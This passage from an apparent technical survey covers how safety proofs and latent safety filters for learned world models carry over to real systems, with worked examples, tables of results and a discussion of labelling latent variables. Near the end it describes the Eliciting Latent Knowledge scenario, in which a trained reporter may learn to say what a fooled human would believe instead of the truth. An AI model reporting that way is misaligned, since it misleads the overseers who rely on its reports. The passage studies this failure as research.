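| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The model with the longer history predicted better, even though force was harder to read from it. In these simulations the sun's pull is the same in every run, so a planet's position and velocity determine both the force and the ellipse. The two models may therefore both encode the full state. The design affects which functions of the state are easy to read, and prediction error is no reason to prefer force over the ellipse. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, so their results do not show whether the short-history model would also extrapolate according to Newton's law.

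### A test on a physical system

Developers have tested most methods for causal representation learning only on data they simulated themselves. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead tested three methods on images from a light tunnel, which contains a lamp with adjustable red, green and blue brightness, two rotating polarizing filters and a camera. The three brightness levels and two filter angles are the true latent state, and the researchers chose them at random according to each method's assumptions. A network trained with labels could recover all five from the images, so the images contained the necessary information.

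A contrastive method that uses interventions reached an MCC of only 0.285 on the real images, compared with 0.891 on images from a noise-free simulator of the same tunnel. The method assumes that the state determines the image exactly, but in the real tunnel the lamp flickers and the camera adds noise.

A multiview method is designed to find variables that two sets of measurements share. It recovered the three colors from the camera and the light sensors, but failed to recover the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors, even though the angle sensors measure them almost directly.

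CITRIS, a method for time series with known intervention targets, failed on both real and simulated images. The average R² between each setting and its assigned coordinates, ideally 1, was 0.09 on real images and 0.12 on simulated ones. The highest R² between a setting and coordinates assigned to something else was above 0.6 on both.

The contrastive method worked on the simulated images but failed on the real tunnel, probably because it relied on a false assumption about the observation map. The other two methods did about equally badly on both, so real-world noise cannot be the main reason they failed. Gamella and colleagues checked their code against the original experiments and searched over training settings, but could not rule out unsuitable architectures or too little data. Because they generated the tunnel's settings artificially, the experiments test assumptions about the observation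 map and not about the causal relations among hidden variables in nature.

### False assumptions or failed optimization

Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that identifiability theory needs a firmer empirical basis. Two of them, Balestriero and Klindt, later helped prove the LeJEPA theorem. They object that the theorems often assume data that nobody has, such as states spread evenly over a sphere with partners scattered equally in all directions. Image cropping, an important step in practical training, does not produce such pairs. They also object that the theorems describe only the perfect optimum, not the starting weights or the course of training.

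A proposed extension of the theory would start from realistic models of the data and include finite samples and training dynamics. So far it is a research programme without theorems of its own. Its proponents answer the opposing view, that larger models and more data drive progress, by arguing that some apparent gains in generalization occur because larger data sets already contain the test situations. Trained models can also do better than the theory guarantees, since they sometimes recover variables that no theorem says they will.

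Some theory now addresses false assumptions directly. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) includes a result on approximate recovery and tests it on synthetic data. The result covers groups of variables, but approximate recovery of single variables remains an open problem.

In a simulator, one can often tell the two explanations apart by computing the training loss of an encoder that outputs the true state, paired with the best dynamics model for that encoder. If this loss is clearly lower than the trained model's, the optimization failed or the network could not represent the solution. If the trained model's loss is just as low, the objective does not single out the true state on these data, and longer training will not help. The invertible mixing experiment suits this check because the correct encoder is the inverse of a known network.

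## Carrying a safety proof from the latent state to the real system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes using a verifier to prove that an AI system's behavior in a world model meets a formal safety specification. The proof applies to the real world only to the extent that the model represents it accurately.

If the world model is learned, the proof concerns learned latent states. Three conditions must hold before it applies to the real system:

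- The latent model follows the real dynamics closely.
- The safety condition has a counterpart in latent terms.
- No unsafe state shares a latent value with a safe one.

Prediction error measures only the first. For the third, *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent safe set, the set of latent values to which the encoder maps no unsafe state. If a proof shows that the learned state stays inside this set, the true state is safe. The true states that share a latent value form its fiber, and one unsafe state in the fiber excludes that value from the set, along with every other state in the fiber.

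### An exact latent model that misses a failure

A latent safety filter checks each proposed action using the learned state and overrides the action if it looks unsafe. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system in which such a filter fails although its latent model is exact. The true state has two variables, and the encoder keeps only the first, so u = s₁. In a simple version,

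ds₁/dt = a and ds₂/dt = s₂,

where a is the action. The system is safe as long as S(s) = 1 − s₁ − s₂ is at least zero. Let s₁ start at 0 and let the controller always choose a = 0, so that s₁ stays at 0 and S = 1 − s₂. If s₂ starts at 0.01, it grows as 0.01eᵗ, and S reaches zero at t = ln 100, or about 4.6.

| Time | Hidden variable s₂ | True safety S | Learned state u | Latent safety 1 − u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
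| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| 4.6 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 4.03 | −3.03 | 0 | 1 |

The latent model du/dt = a predicts the learned state perfectly throughout.

If s₂ starts at exactly 0, it stays there and the system remains safe. In both runs, the learned state and the action are 0 at all times. A monitor that uses only latents and actions therefore receives the same input in both runs and gives the same output. If it sounds an alarm in the run that fails, it also sounds one in the safe run. This holds however complicated the monitor is and however much history it stores. Telling the two runs apart requires a different encoder or another source of information about s₂.

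Some monitors do catch errors that affect the learned state. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, make a filter more cautious when new observations differ from the latent predictions. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone, absent from the training data, that increased its speed by half. The prediction error rose, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle in time. An earlier filter uses disagreement within an ensemble of models as its warning signal, and that disagreement stayed low. In the system above, however, the prediction error is always zero, so Cao and Bansal's filter would not become more cautious either.

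The example doesn't contradict the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues, because every latent value corresponds to some unsafe states, so the latent safe set is empty. The failure also requires that s₂ be hidden and grow, and that safety fall without limit as it grows. If S were 1 − s₁ − 0.5 tanh(s₂), for instance, s₂ could reduce safety by at most 0.5, so 0.5 − u would be a valid but conservative certificate. If s₂ affected the learned state through ds₁/dt = a + c·s₂, one could compute s₂ as (du/dt − a)/c, although a small c would magnify measurement noise.

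### The two margins of a latent certificate

When the hidden information has limited effects, a latent proof can carry over with a safety margin. Suppose the hottest spot on the block must stay at or below 80 degrees, but the encoder keeps only the average temperature u. True safety is S(s) = 80 minus the temperature of the hottest spot, and the latent barrier is B(u) = 80 − u. A barrier must satisfy

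dB/dt ≥ −αB

in the latent model, for some positive rate α. If α is 0.25 per minute, the average temperature may rise each minute by at most a quarter of its remaining distance to 80. At B = 0 the barrier cannot fall any further, so in the model the average never exceeds 80 degrees.

The first margin covers model error. Let ε be the largest gap, over all reachable states, between the real rate of change of u and the predicted one, and let K be the most that B can change per unit of u. In the real system,

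dB/dt ≥ −αB − Kε.

The right side is zero at B = −Kε/α, so if B starts above that value, it cannot fall below it. With K = 1 and ε = 0.5 degrees per minute, the average temperature can reach 82 degrees. Lutkus and colleagues proved this part.

Mootz and colleagues add the second margin, the fiber defect D. For each latent value, choose a reference state, here a block with the same temperature throughout. D is the largest amount by which true safety at another reachable state with the same latent value falls below that of the reference state. If the hottest spot is never more than 3 degrees above the average, D = 3. The barrier must also not overstate safety at the reference state, which it doesn't here because the two are equal. Together these facts give

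S(s) ≥ S(reference state) − D ≥ B(u) − D ≥ −(Kε/α + D).

The hottest spot can therefore reach 85 degrees. To guarantee a limit of 80, the engineer can use the barrier 75 − u, which keeps the average at or below 77 and the hottest spot at or below 80. But the engineer must check separately that the controller satisfies the barrier condition for this stricter barrier.

The fiber defect depends on the safety condition. An encoder that drops the block's position has zero defect for a temperature limit but may have a large defect for a position limit.

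### Hidden variables that fade and hidden variables that grow

Whether the fiber defect is finite depends on how the information missing from the learned state evolves. A latent controller gives identical actions to two runs with identical learned states. In a linear system, the difference between their true states therefore evolves as if there were no controller, and the controller cannot correct it. A system is detectable from the learned state if every such difference decays to zero on its own.

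For safety, Mootz and colleagues need only a weaker condition, that hidden components that don't die out have no effect on S. Their result covers linear systems in which the observable part of the state stays bounded and no hidden component is exactly on the boundary between growth and decay. If the condition holds, every properly calibrated barrier carries over to the real system with a finite margin. If it fails, no continuous function of the learned state is a valid certificate, except in degenerate cases. An engineer who knows the true linear system can test the condition before training a controller.

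A finite margin can still be too large to be useful. Mootz and colleagues illustrate this with ds₂/dt = s₁ − k·s₂ and S = 1 − s₁ − 0.5s₂. With s₁ held at 0.5 and s₂ starting between −0.5 and 0.8, the latent barrier 1 − u stays at 0.5 for any decay rate k.

| Decay rate k | Largest s₂ | Lowest true safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0 or negative | No limit | No limit |

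Training may not preserve the state components that a controller needs. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that a controller that sees only the learned state can stabilize a linear system exactly when the system is detectable from that state. The paper also shows that the usual JEPA objective, which combines prediction of the next learned state with the Gaussian term SIGReg, can reach its minimum even when the encoder drops every growing component. In the paper's construction, the decaying components evolve independently of the growing ones. The encoder keeps only the decaying components and rescales them to a standard Gaussian, which minimizes both terms.

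The positive theorem for LeJEPA doesn't cover this case, because here the learned state has fewer coordinates than the true one.

To address this, Toso and colleagues also train the model to reconstruct a sequence of actions from the learned states before and after it. If the actions vary enough and the reconstruction is exact, the encoder keeps every direction of the state space that the actions can reach in that number of steps. This guarantee does not cover variables that no action influences.

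### Estimating the margins for a cart and pole

The cart-and-pole task is a physical example of a missing safety variable. The cart must stay within 2 metres of the centre of its track, but an encoder might keep only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or speed, so the latent model can still be exact. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with the same initial pole state but different initial cart states. The learned states, actions and prediction errors were identical throughout, but one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9 seconds.

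They also trained 60 small encoders to compress the four state variables into two. For half of them, an extra training term rewarded keeping the cart's position readable.

| | Without the extra term | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated model error, average | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Estimated fiber defect, median | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Encoders for which the bound leaves a usable safe region | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

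The safety function was 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position in metres. A defect of 0.80 therefore corresponds to an uncertainty of 1.6 metres, and a defect of 0.03 to about 6 centimetres. Model error did not reflect this difference and was, on average, slightly larger for the better encoders.

The table excludes one encoder without the extra term because its controller let the cart leave the track. In that run, the latent barrier was still 0.26 when the cart reached the edge. The other 59 controllers kept the cart on the track, so the comparison concerns what the bound could support, not how well the controllers performed.

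Mootz and colleagues estimated the margins from samples, so even the good encoders have no formal certificate. The result also depends on the rate α in the margin Kε/α. The table uses α = 4, and with α = 1 only three of the 30 better encoders had a usable region. All the encoders received the true state as input, unlike encoders of camera images.

### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Real sensor data can lack safety-relevant information before the encoder processes it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes two cases. In an estimation gap, the observations don't reveal whether the system is unsafe now. In a prediction gap, they reveal a failure only once it happens, as with the blown fuse in chain B.

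They demonstrated both gaps on a robot arm. In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 degrees. With a filter that used only color images, the arm failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With a filter that also used an infrared camera, it lifted the pan every time. In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. With color images alone, the model gave a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor as well, it did so for only one such movement.

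To detect estimation gaps, Kim and colleagues estimate the fraction of the uncertainty about the safety label that an observation removes. For the wax, this fraction was 0.22 for color images and 0.80 for infrared ones. A probe's accuracy differed much less, 87% versus 97%, because most of the wax images were safe. For the rice, color images scored 0.96, since a spill is easy to see after it happens. Detecting a prediction gap therefore requires a different test of the model's forecasts several steps ahead.

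They also tried a remedy for each gap. For the wax, they trained a model to reconstruct both color and infrared images from color images alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although the model's encoding of the color images still revealed little about whether the wax was too hot. This is perhaps because the model learned that lifting the pan reduces the risk. But without a good estimate of the temperature, the filter lifted the pan earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with the infrared camera did.

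For the rice, they used 50 recorded spills to set the alarm threshold so that the filter would miss about 12% of spills. This gave a threshold of 0.02 predicted spill probability for the model that used only color images and 0.24 for the model that also used touch. With these thresholds, both filters allowed a spill in 14% of 50 trials with full bottles. With empty bottles, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed it in 60% of trials and the color-only filter in 18%.

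### Overlap: how many safe actions a filter must refuse

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how much of this caution the learned state makes unavoidable. They record transitions, label each one safe or unsafe by its outcome, and group them into cells with similar latent states and actions. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

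Suppose three cells contain 60, 30 and 10 safe transitions and 0, 1 and 20 unsafe ones, respectively. The overlap is 40%, because 40 of the 100 safe transitions share a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded unsafe transition must refuse the second and third cells, including their 40 safe transitions, but can accept the first. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse.

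The researchers used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulated maze. A planner steers a ball to a goal, and only the camera shows where a randomly placed block is. In the first design, a safety classifier uses the latent state of an already trained world model. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. The researchers calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

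| Measure | Classifier on the world model | Labels in the world model's training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted when the block causes the danger | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The planner also reached 72% of goals without a filter, but the ball hit a wall in 37% of episodes and the block in 11%. With the separate encoder, these rates fell to 6% and 1%. The other two filters allowed even fewer wall contacts, partly because they often stopped the ball altogether.

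The third row shows a weakness of average guarantees. The first filter accepted only 1.8% of all unsafe actions, as intended, but 15% of those that were unsafe because of the block. To find out why, the researchers compared 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The first filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. Its encoder had discarded the block, even though the block was visible in the input images. The world model's training included the action-reconstruction term of Toso and colleagues, but this term did little to make the encoder retain the block, because no action moves it.

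The overlap depends on cell size. With twice as many latent cells, it fell to about 85% for the first design and 37% for the third. The actual filters refused fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests because a classifier can also distinguish transitions within a cell. The comparison covers one simulated environment and one world model, with a single training run for each of the first two designs.

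### Verifying a discrete latent model

Another approach is to learn a latent model with finitely many states, which existing verification software can analyze exhaustively. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) does this for a policy already trained by reinforcement learning. The method uses the policy's behavior to learn an encoder that maps each state to a short string of bits. It also learns the transition probabilities between these strings and a simplified policy that chooses actions based on the bits. The resulting model is called a VAE-MDP, after the variational autoencoder and the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP is a POMDP whose state is fully observed.

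The method assumes that labels such as "unsafe" are known for every state and copies them into reserved bits, so a currently unsafe state never shares a latent value with a safe one. But two states that are both safe now can still share a latent value, even if only one of them is about to fail.

The guarantee is an approximate form of bisimulation. Let L_P be the average difference between the real distribution of the next latent state and the predicted one, where the difference is the largest gap in probability for any event. Consider the probability of eventually reaching a labelled state, discounted by γ as in the bisimulation metric. Averaged over the states that the simplified policy visits in the real system, the real and latent values of this probability differ by at most

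γL_P/(1 − γ).

Intuitively, each step adds an average discrepancy of at most L_P, and the discount factors γ, γ², γ³, … sum to γ/(1 − γ).

As with DeepMDP's average bound, rare states have little effect on this bound. Delgrange and colleagues also bound the difference between two particular states with the same latent value, but this bound is larger by the factor 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂), where ξ(s) is the long-run share of time the policy spends in s. If the policy visits one of the states once in 1,000 steps, the factor exceeds 1,000. States just before a failure are often rare, so the factor is often large for them. A different policy would visit different states, so L_P would have to be estimated again.

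The VAE-MDP's training reduces L_P only indirectly, and without safeguards the encoder tended to use very few latent states. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) therefore include the terms of the bound in the training objective. Their WAE-MDP produced simplified policies up to ten times faster. They then computed the discounted probability of failure in the latent model for five standard control tasks. Failure meant, for example, that a pole tipped too far or a car did not reach its goal. The last column applies the bound above to their estimates of L_P, with γ = 0.99.

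| Task | Latent states | Failure probability in the latent model | Estimated L_P | Bound on the difference from the real system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.032 | 0.40 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0 | 0.38 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.002 | 0.65 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.070 | 0.13 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.54 | 53 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so these bounds guarantee nothing. A bound of 0.05 would require L_P to be about 0.0005. The true values of L_P may be much lower than the estimates, because the estimation method also counts randomness that the model predicts correctly. For a fair coin toss, the estimate would be 0.5 even with a perfect model. The simplified policies also earned about as much reward as the original ones, which is some evidence that the latent states retain what matters for control. But the formal result applies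 to the latent model, and these numbers are not enough to extend it to the real system.

### Giving names to latent variables

The identifiability theorems do not determine which part of the learned state means "hot". Copying a known label into the latent state avoids this problem. Otherwise, finding that part requires labelled examples, and which examples are enough depends on the ambiguity that the theorems leave.

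| Remaining ambiguity | Examples that settle "T is below 80" |
|---|---|
| Permutation of finitely many states | One labelled visit to each latent state |
| Permutation and componentwise maps | Two states that differ only in temperature, to find the coordinate; then labels just below and just above 80 |
| Rotation or reflection of d standardized coordinates | Exact temperature readings at d linearly independent learned states |
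| Affine map of d coordinates | Exact readings at d + 1 states that don't lie in one hyperplane |
| Arbitrary invertible map | No finite number is enough |

In the componentwise case, if we can choose which states to label, each label can halve the interval that contains the threshold. Ten labels then narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

The classes also differ in whether measurements in easy cases determine the answer in hard ones. If temperature is a linear function of the learned state, readings from blocks at 20 to 40 degrees also determine where 80 degrees lies. But measurement errors grow with distance from those readings. In one dimension, errors of half a degree at 20 and 40 can become an error of 2.5 degrees at 80. Under a componentwise map, the same readings show which coordinate is temperature and in which direction it rises, but leave the threshold for 80 undetermined.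 With finitely many states, labels for visited states don't identify the others. Under the distance-dependent rotation, labels from states near the average can even be misleading about states farther away.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe a version of this problem in which the hard cases fool the people who provide the labels. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. People watch the videos and record whether the diamond is still there. Developers use these answers to train a "reporter", which answers the same question from the AI's internal state. The reporter might learn to find the part of that state that represents the diamond, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the video would believe.

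Both reporters give the right answer whenever people judge correctly, so more examples of that kind cannot distinguish them. They disagree if a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, but a person who labels that video will agree with the second reporter. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider many training strategies and describe how each could fail.

Identifiability can narrow the choice of reporters but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the learned state recovers the block's temperature and the fogging of the camera lens as separate coordinates. "The image looks cool" depends on both, so a reporter restricted to one coordinate cannot represent it exactly. But if the state also includes the reading on a thermometer's display, "the display is below 80" and "the block is below 80" each depend on one coordinate, and they agree whenever the thermometer works. To distinguish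 them, someone has to know the block's true temperature in at least one case where the thermometer is wrong.

### Does a safety proof need the full state?

A proof can work without full identifiability if the learned state preserves the distinctions that matter for safety. An encoder that outputs only temperature discards the block's position, but its fiber defect for a temperature limit is zero. If the next temperature depends only on the current one and the heater setting, the latent model can also be exact. The safety condition for linear systems allows the encoder to discard even more, including hidden variables that affect safety, as long as those variables fade. For control, Zhang, Amin and colleagues consider it unclear whether near-optimal long-term decisions in a POMDP require accurately recovering its transition and observation probabilities.

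Full recovery of the true state would remove the need to show, for each safety condition, that the learned state preserves the relevant distinctions. Estimating the fiber defect requires access to true states, estimating the overlap requires labelled outcomes, and each estimate applies to only one safety condition. A theorem that guarantees an invertible map between true and learned states would show that each fiber contains a single state, so the defect would be zero for every safety condition, including those nobody considered during training. Zhang, Amin and colleagues similarly point out that a fully recovered model can be reused for planning from new starting states and for new rewards. The advantage of full recovery depends on assumptions about the true system that may be harder to check than a single fiber defect.

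Full recovery of the true state is not sufficient for a safety proof either. To write the safety condition in latent terms, an engineer must also know which physical quantity each latent variable represents. The dynamics model may also be wrong for states and actions that the training data doesn't cover. The barrier argument uses the largest model error over all states that the new controller can reach, whereas training reduces the average error on data from an earlier policy. As the example of the rarely varied heater showed, a model can fit such data almost perfectly and still mispredict the effects of untried actions.

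A safety filter makes this mismatch worse because it intervenes near the limit, where a careful behavior policy seldom goes. Statistical calibration has the same weakness. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian calibrated their filters on random actions. They leave it to future work to extend the guarantee to actions that a planner proposes. For the heated block, a proof would depend on what emergency cooling does at 78 or 79 degrees, which a cautious operator may never have recorded.
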